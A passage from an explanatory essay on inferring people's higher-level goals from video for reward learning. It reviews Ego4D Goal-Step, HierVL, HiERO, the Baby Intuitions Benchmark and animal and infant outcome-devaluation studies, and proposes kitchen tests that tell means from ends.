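If the person then takes out the ladle, the probability of soup rises to 0.48/0.50, or 0.96. So one more second of video may be enough to identify the parent goal, provided both parents were on the list.

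The parent also determines which outcome a learner should reward. Here each goal is the last one in the model, so it has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0.

| How things end up | Reward if the goal is soup | Reward if the goal is a tidy kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Soup ready, drawer left open | 1 | 0 |
| No soup, cutlery put away, drawer shut | 0 | 1 |
| Drawer open, nothing else changed | 0 | 0 |

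The last row is the final frame of the clip. A reward learner that treats this frame as the goal would reward the one outcome in the table that has no value in itself under either parent. Under soup, an open drawer is useful because it leads to the ladle. Under tidying, it is useful only until the cutlery is inside, after which the person has to shut it.

A person can also have both goals at once. Baker and colleagues mention a chef who sends someone to fetch two eggs, which helps with both a frittata and a soufflé. A cook might likewise take out the ladle and drop in a clean spoon before shutting the drawer. A strict tree, in which every step has exactly one parent, has to assign opening the drawer to either the soup or the tidying, so it will mispredict what the cook does if one of the two goals disappears.

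### Goals, steps and substeps in Ego4D

The drawer example starts from a ready-made list of goals and what people do to pursue each one. *Ego4D Goal-Step* attempts to write such lists from real recordings. Its annotators watched full-length videos, because a clip of somebody boiling salted water doesn't show that the water is for pasta. They marked the goal first, then divided it into steps and the steps into substeps.

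| Level | Example | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make an omelette with toasted bread | 19.6 minutes |
| Step | Toast the bread | 50 seconds |
| Substep | Preheat the pan | 19 seconds |

The goal labels cover 7,353 videos, or 2,807 hours, and come from a list of 319 goals. The 47,721 steps and substeps cover only cooking. Their combined length is 430 hours, which is more than the 368 hours of video they come from because substeps lie inside steps.

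For each step, annotators were given the template "the camera wearer did X in order to Y" and told to put Y before X. This prompted them directly for a purpose, unlike the instructions for Ego4D's original narrations. But the published labels include "crack eggs" and "beat eggs with chopsticks", which still describe what the hands are doing. Like the labels for a step's role in *EgoIntent*, these labels are about one level above the movement.

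Annotators also marked each step as essential, optional or irrelevant to the goal. Cracking eggs is essential to an omelette, adding hot sauce is optional, and answering the phone is irrelevant. In the training data for one of the tests, about 82 per cent of the marked segments were essential, and the rest were split almost evenly between the other two labels.

These marks are useful to a reward learner. The "irrelevant" label identifies video segments that fall within "make omelette" but don't contribute to the omelette. However, the label only means irrelevant to the dish. Drinking tea while the eggs cook also gets this label, although the tea may be what the cook enjoys most. In the host's kitchen, the phone call in which the friend cancels would be irrelevant to the soup, even though it reveals what the soup was for.

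### How well models find the levels

The dataset's creators trained existing video models to find the labelled goals and steps. The table shows the best result for each task on the test videos. All scores run from 0 to 100, but the tasks use different measures, so only scores for the same kind of task are roughly comparable.

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Find and name goals in a complete video | 45.9 |
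| Find and name steps and substeps in a complete video | 14.0 |
| Name the current goal as the video plays | 24.5 |
| Name the current step or substep as the video plays | 10.8 |
| Find the stretch that matches a written description of a step | 10.7 |

Goals may have been easier to find partly because many videos contain a single goal that fills most of the recording. A model that named goals as the video played also scored noticeably better once its memory reached 256 seconds or more. For steps, extending the model's detailed short-term memory from 4 to 8 seconds helped, but extending it further to 16 added little.

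Learning about steps helped with substeps, and vice versa. A model trained on both found 15.8 per cent of described steps, compared with 13.9 per cent after training on steps alone. For substeps, the figure rose from 6.4 to 8.7 per cent. Adding an equal number of ordinary narrations from the same videos helped less, so the gain didn't come only from having more examples.

Training on goals and steps together brought no such benefit, even though the link from a step to the goal it serves matters most for telling means from ends. Adding steps to the training data lowered the score for finding goals from 42.2 to 37.1, and adding goals barely changed the score for steps (9.9 before, 9.7 after). *Ego4D Goal-Step* attributes this to the difference in length between goals and steps and to the small number of goal examples (583, compared with about 32,000 steps and substeps).

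### Clips matched to sentences, videos to summaries

Ashutosh, Girdhar and colleagues (2023), in *HierVL*, trained a network on two levels together. At the lower level, it learns to place each short clip near its own narration, such as "he turns on the cooker", in a shared space of embeddings. At the upper level, it combines 16 clips from one recording and learns to place the combination near the annotator's summary, such as "he makes spaghetti dinner". The upper level requires that

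similarity(video i, summary i) > similarity(video i, summary j)

for every other summary j. Training alternates between the levels, and errors at the upper level also change how the network represents single clips.

The closest comparison is EgoVLP, an earlier network with a similar design that learned only from clips and narrations. Ashutosh and colleagues also trained a version of their own network that used the summaries but had no upper level, treating each summary as a description of one randomly chosen clip. The figures are percentages of correct answers to questions with five options, so guessing would score 20.

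| Test | Clips and narrations only | Summaries without an upper level | Full HierVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the video that fits a summary | 89.0 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Choose the video whose clips are in the right order | 20.0 | 20.0 | 26.8 |
| Choose the clip that fits a narration, from different videos | 90.1 | 90.7 | 90.5 |
| Choose the clip that fits a narration, from one video | 54.0 | 50.5 | 52.4 |

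Training on both levels raised the score for summaries by 6.4 points over the clips-only network. Adding summaries to the training accounted for 4.7 points of that gain, and the upper level added the other 1.7. The upper level mattered more for order, where nothing else beat guessing, though its score of 26.8 is still low. Matching clips to narrations didn't clearly improve.

If parent goals determine the next step as strongly as they do in the drawer example, a network that has learned about them should predict people's actions better. In one Ego4D test, a model predicts the next 20 actions, and a perfect list has an error of 0. HierVL's error was 0.928, compared with 0.945 for the version without an upper level, which is a small gain on a very hard task. The benefit could still be larger for the single next step, because a long sequence can continue in many reasonable ways even when the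 goal is clear.

Ashutosh and colleagues say that narrations capture what is happening and summaries capture why, but the summaries often don't give a reason. One of their examples, "he was painting in a drawing room", gives the activity and the place but no reason for painting. Even "he makes spaghetti dinner" gives a reason only for the steps in making the dinner.

The benefit of this training to a single clip is also limited, because the network computes the clip's embedding from its frames alone. Identical footage of an opening drawer therefore gets the same embedding whether it came from a recording of someone making soup or tidying. Training on summaries can teach the network that open drawers tend to go with cooking, which gives it a better prior, but only the combined embedding of the whole video can reflect which activity this drawer was part of.

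### A hierarchy without step labels

Annotators for *Ego4D Goal-Step* took about 7.5 times the length of the footage to divide it into steps and substeps. In *HiERO*, Peirone, Pistilli and Averta (2025) tried to avoid that work by learning the levels from ordinary narrations.

Their network cuts a recording into short segments and first mixes information between neighbours in time. It then groups segments that have similar embeddings, even if they are far apart in the recording, and mixes information within each group. Training moves each segment's embedding closer to those of all the narrations from around the same time, so actions that often happen together end up with similar embeddings. Training also moves the embeddings within each group closer together. To find the steps in a new video, the network groups the video's segments, either coarsely or finely.

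On EgoProceL, a collection of first-person videos of practical tasks, this method scored 44.5 out of 100 for dividing videos into steps, compared with 32.0 for the best earlier method. However, applying the same grouping to EgoVLP's existing embeddings scored 40.0, so the new training accounts for 4.5 points of the improvement. On Ego4D, the new training raised the share of described steps found from 10.7 to 11.6 per cent without any step labels.

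The groups represent what Peirone and colleagues call functional similarity, meaning that their members serve the same objective. However, the network measures which actions occur together and resemble each other. Peeling a carrot and cutting an onion belong together by either standard. Cooking and listening to the radio also occur together, though the radio has no function in preparing the meal. A group also has no direction, so if it contains both chopping and frying, it doesn't show that the cook chops in order to fry.

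Some of the network's mistakes are between steps and substeps. In one video, it confuses the step "cook or prepare the vegetables" with "cut the pepper", and in another it labels the mixing of ingredients as one of the possible substeps of mixing. Peirone and colleagues attribute many failures to ambiguity in the dataset, where the same action may count as a step or a substep. That seems fair, but it means the labels blur the distinction between a means and the end it serves.

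*HiERO-StepG @ Ego4D Step Grounding Challenge* (Zenotto, Peirone and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up system entered in the 2026 Ego4D contest for finding described steps. The system, which was not trained on labelled steps, found 56.3 per cent of the steps and came second to an entry that found 63.0 per cent. The dataset's own baseline found 10.7 per cent in 2023, so systems have become much better at this task.

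In the contest, however, the system receives a description of every step, so it doesn't have to work out the steps itself. It assumes that the descriptions are in the order in which the steps happen. On the validation videos, enforcing this order raised the score from 15.7 to 35.3 per cent, the largest gain from any part of the method. The system can find when "open drawer", "take ladle" and "stir soup" each happened, but someone else has already decided that these are the steps and that soup is the goal.

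### Goals missing from the list

Each of these models can infer only the goals in its list or prior. In the mazes, every goal is a place, so the fixed-goal model can't represent an alien that is wandering for pleasure. Fitting the model to that alien's path instead gives a lower β, which means the alien is treated as heading for one of the places in an unusually careless way. Because a missing goal looks like poor planning, a designer who sees a surprisingly low β should check whether the list is incomplete before concluding that the person planned badly.

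Annotators for *Ego4D Goal-Step* could choose "other" and describe what they saw, and the researchers used these descriptions to add categories to the list. A language model drafted the steps by listing instructions for each goal. The list therefore covers what people visibly do and what recipes usually include. The host's friend is in neither, so a model that has to choose from a list of dishes will output "make soup" with high confidence, and more training on the same labels will only increase that confidence.

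The highest label is still only where the annotators stopped, so a reward for making soup remains wrong for the host. But the hierarchy moves the error to the top of a 20-minute activity, where it is usually less harmful than an error at every drawer, because people's reasons for cooking change less often than the contents of their drawers.

### When soup is enough

A designer could reply that many systems never need to infer higher-level goals. *Ego4D Goal-Step* suggests using its labels for step-by-step guidance through smart glasses. Someone who asks for help with an omelette has already chosen the goal. The glasses need to identify which step comes next, which steps the cook can skip and when the dish is finished, none of which depends on who will eat it.

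The same goes for a household robot that somebody has asked for soup. A limited top goal is probably the right design for both, as long as a person chooses the task.

None of these video studies, however, tested its hierarchy on a robot, used it to set a reward, or trained an agent on the result. They measured how well networks find, name and match stretches of video. A network could do all of that perfectly without having to choose between opening a drawer and using the ladle on the counter.

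## Testing whether the learner has found the means or the end

A designer would normally test a learned reward on clips that the learner hasn't seen. This test can't show whether the reward is for chopped onion or for soup, because both rewards predict the same actions whenever chopping leads to soup. Their predictions differ on evenings when someone who wants soup leaves the onion whole, and a collection of clips labelled "cut onion" contains no such evenings. Continuous recordings would contain some, but perhaps very few. A learner with the wrong reward could then predict nearly every action correctly, as it could for someone who works through 99 dull days to reach a goal on day 100.

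The designer has to change the kitchen to find out whether a reward is for the means or the end. The shuffled and single frames in *EgoIntent* only show which parts of a video a model uses.

### A tub, a tin, a broken cooker and endless onions

The designer can make the two rewards lead to different behavior in four ways: supplying the means ready-made, providing another way to reach the end, making the end impossible or unwanted, or letting the robot repeat the means without limit.

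The table gives the predictions for three rewards. The robot gets the first for each onion it chops, the second at every moment while there is chopped onion on the board, and the third once, for soup. We assume that the robot knows what its actions lead to and that every action takes a little effort. The last column describes an imagined robot whose reward we don't know.

| Change to the kitchen | Paid for chopping | Paid while chopped onion is on the board | Paid for soup | Imagined robot |
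|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tub of chopped onion in the fridge | Chops more onions | Puts the tub's onion on the board and stops | Makes soup from the tub | Makes soup from the tub |
| A tin of soup in the cupboard | Chops every onion | Chops one and stops | Heats the tin | Chops one and makes soup |
| A broken cooker | Chops every onion | Chops one and stops | Leaves the onions whole | Chops one and stops |
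| Onions that never run out | Chops all night | Chops one and stops | Chops one and makes soup | Chops one and makes soup |

The designer has to watch the whole episode, because checking only whether the robot used the knife would not distinguish the two middle columns for the tub, where neither robot chops, or for the endless onions, where both chop one. This matters for video models that score frames, because they reward what a frame shows, such as chopped onion on a board.

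The imagined robot behaves as if it wants soup in two tests, but it ignores the tin and chops an onion it can't cook. It might get a reward of 1 the first time chopped onion appears on the board and 5 for soup. Cooking from scratch would then give it 6 and heating the tin only 5, and with a broken cooker it could still get 1. But the robot could behave the same way if it were rewarded only for soup and were following a routine from a kitchen where the cooker always worked and there were no tins.

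One test is to let the robot keep learning in the kitchen with the broken cooker. If it is rewarded only for soup, it should eventually stop chopping. Another test is to examine the reward directly. The designer films one episode in which a cook chops an onion beside the broken cooker and then leaves, and another in which the cook leaves without chopping it. The mixed reward will give the chopping episode a higher total, but a reward for soup alone won't. The totals must cover complete episodes, since a shaped reward can add points for chopping and subtract them later.

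Making soup unwanted is harder than making it impossible, because a robot with a fixed reward for soup gets the same reward whether or not anyone is hungry. It might pass every test in the table and still cook for a friend who isn't coming. For the host, soup is itself a means, so the designer would have to repeat the tests one level up, with yesterday's soup in the fridge, a friend who would be as happy in a restaurant, a cancelled dinner, and a freezer with unlimited room for soup.

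### When the food turns bad

Psychologists make an end unwanted by giving an animal an aversion to the food it has been working for, a method called *outcome devaluation*. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other. Adams and Dickinson then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food.

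In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed the lever less. A general loss of appetite can't explain this, because every rat had an aversion to one of the foods, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The lever produced no food during the main test, so the rats couldn't learn by tasting that it now led to something unpleasant. They had to rely on what they had already learned about which food the lever earned.

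However, an animal that keeps pressing doesn't necessarily value pressing. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sugar pellets pressed as much as other rats while the levers produced nothing. When pressing delivered pellets again, they pressed less than the others. The first result alone would suggest that they liked pressing levers, but the second suggests that they were pressing out of habit. Likewise, the imagined robot doesn't necessarily value chopping if it keeps chopping beside a broken cooker.

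Early steps are especially likely to mislead. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) taught thirsty rats to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse. Immediately after one session in which the actions earned sugar water, 8 rats got an injection that made them ill. Another 8 got it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. The next day, with no reward available, the rats injected immediately did the second action less than the other rats, but did the first just as much.

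In a second experiment, all the rats fell ill straight after the session, and half of them tasted the sugar water again before the test. That half did less of the first action than the other rats. It seems the rats had to experience the sugar water as unpleasant before they did less of the action furthest from it.

Chopping an onion is also an early step. A robot that stores a value for each step, instead of making a new plan each time, could be similarly slow to adjust when the end changes. A designer should therefore test both the first step and the last step before the end, and test again once the robot has experienced the change.

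### A hand on the lid of a box

Experiments with infants test how an observer interprets someone else's action, which is closer to learning from video. Woodward and Sommerville (2000), in *Twelve-Month-Old Infants Interpret Action in Context*, showed infants a person touching the lid of a box, an action that could be aimed at the box or at something inside it. When the person went on to grasp a toy inside the box, the infants later treated the touch on its own as aimed at the toy. In a second experiment, the two actions came in the same order, but touching the lid no longer helped the person get the toy, and the infants didn't connect the two actions.

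Infants can't say what they think an action is for, so researchers measure how long they look. *Shifting goals* (Gerson, Mahajan and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment from 2005 in which there were two cloths, each with a different toy at its far end. A woman repeatedly pulled one cloth towards her and picked up its toy, until the infants lost interest. The experimenters then swapped the toys. Sometimes the woman reached for the same cloth, which now held a different toy, and sometimes for the other cloth, which now held the toy she had taken before. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the toy was different, which suggests that they had expected her to want the same toy. They didn't do this if the toy had originally been beside the cloth instead of on it, even though she had still pulled the cloth and then taken the toy.

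The swap gives the woman another way to reach the old toy, as the tin of soup does in the kitchen. The toy beside the cloth is a useful extra control for machines, because a network that groups actions that tend to occur together would connect the cloth with the toy whether the toy is on the cloth or beside it. A designer should check that the connection disappears when the first action no longer helps with the second.

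Practice may affect how infants interpret such actions. Gerson and colleagues gave 48 eight-month-olds practice at pulling cloths to reach toys. The infants' success was related to whether they later saw the woman's action as aimed at the toy or at the cloth. A second experiment suggested that watching someone else wasn't enough. Most systems that learn from clips are trained only on observation, though this limit may not apply to machines.

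### Keys that open nothing

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns experiments like these into animations for testing machines. In one set, a shape fetches a key, uses it to remove a green barrier around an object, and then moves to the object. After eight examples, the scene changes, and the barrier may be missing, present but out of the way, or still blocking the object. The machine should predict that the shape will fetch the key only if the barrier is in the way.

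Two of Gandhi and colleagues' networks predicted the shape's actions, and one predicted the next frame of video. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) instead describes a model that uses inverse planning, so it detects that a shape fetching an unnecessary key is taking a needlessly long route. The figures show how often each model rated the sensible ending as more likely than the odd one. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

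| Barrier | Networks predicting actions | Network predicting frames | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 98.8% and 98.8% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Present but out of the way | 55.2% and 78.2% | 77.0% | 97.0% |
| Blocking the object in the sensible ending | 47.1% and 56.8% | 62.9% | 99.7% |

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the models simply predicted that the shape would go straight to the object, which is correct whenever the key isn't needed. From the first row alone, this makes all the models seem to have learned that the key is only a means. Similarly, a learner can pass the test with the tub of onion because it never learned that soup requires chopped onion. Each test therefore needs a matching case in which the means is still necessary.

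The networks may also have done poorly because the barrier in their training examples surrounded the shape instead of the object. The inverse planning model had large advantages, since it received the positions of everything in the scene instead of video, and its designers had programmed in how keys and locks work. Its scores show that a machine with an accurate model of the world can tell when a means is unnecessary, but nobody can write such a complete description of an ordinary kitchen.

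Infants are an imperfect standard too. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues tested 11-month-olds on the same animations. The infants looked longer when a shape moved to a new object or took an inefficient path. But when a shape went to another object instead of its usual one, 47 infants looked about equally long whether or not the shape could still reach the usual one.

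### Learning from failed actions

When an action fails, the last frame doesn't show what the person was trying to achieve. Epstein and Vondrick (2020), in *Learning Goals from Failure*, used this fact in an early attempt to learn goals from video. They used Oops!, a collection of videos in which annotators had marked the moment when things went wrong. Their network divides a video into one-second pieces and learns to classify each one as before, during or after that moment. It also learns to detect videos whose parts are out of order or come from different recordings.

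For about 8,000 of the videos, paid workers wrote what the goal was and what went wrong. Epstein and Vondrick trained the network without these answers, then tested whether a simple decoder could read the subject, verb and object of the answers from what the network had learned.

The network correctly classified 77.9 per cent of the pieces as coming before, during or after the failure. A network first trained on labelled, mostly successful actions reached 64.0 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. The results for the workers' answers are averages over the three words.

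| Source of the features | Right word ranked first | Right word in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Training on failures | 36.3% | 62.3% |
| Training on labelled actions | 30.0% | 63.2% |
| Random features | 30.4% | 51.3% |

Training on failures improved the network's first guess but not its top five. These figures combine two tasks, because the correct answer was the goal for the part of the video before the failure and the mishap for the part after it. None of the comparison networks had trained on Oops! videos without the failure labels, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with that kind of video.

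Epstein and Vondrick also altered the network's representation of a failed action until the network classified it as intentional. After this change, the decoder's top five guesses included the goal 1.6 percentage points more often and the mishap 3.3 points less often.

More recent reward models such as Robometer also use failures, but Robometer scores them against an instruction, so it doesn't have to infer the goal from the failure.

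Failure alone doesn't reveal much about a person's further goals. In Epstein and Vondrick's opening example, someone heats a wine bottle with a blowtorch to open it, and opening it is presumably a means to drinking the wine. What people do after a failure may reveal more. If a drawer sticks and the cook gets a corkscrew from the shelf instead, the cook probably wanted the drawer open only for the corkscrew.

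### Recordings, simulators and the cook

A stuck drawer is a natural version of one of the four tests, and a designer can search long recordings for others. For example, some cooks will make soup from frozen onion or open a tin. The designer has to search for soup, because searching for chopping would miss these cases. The designer should also compare the same person on different evenings, since people who buy frozen onion may enjoy chopping less than people who don't. EPIC-KITCHENS recorded each cook for only three days, so it probably includes few people making the same dish in two ways.

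A long recording might show a cancelled dinner, but it may not show why the host stopped cooking, so the designer needs the host's cooperation. The host could report cancellations, or the designer could offer the host ready-made soup and see whether they still want to cook. The offer wouldn't work as a test for a friend who cares only about being cooked for, but the designer might discover that preference by asking.

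Recordings can show whether a cook with a full bag of onions stops at one, but they can't show whether a reward would keep a robot chopping forever, because people get tired and bags run out. Testing that requires a simulator or a real robot that can continue for a long time. The mazes with more keys than chests were a simulated test of this kind. In a simulator, the designer can also break the cooker or fill the fridge as often as necessary. However, a simulator shows only what the learner rewards, and the designer still needs evidence from the host to know whether the host wants that.

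The robot experiments on DVD, VIP, Rank2Reward and motion prediction did not look for an end beyond the last frame, so they included none of these tests. The frame-predicting network in the key animations comes closer, but it isn't a reward model. It is unclear whether anyone has run all four tests on another video reward model. A designer could make a first attempt without a robot by filming two complete episodes for each test and comparing the model's total rewards.
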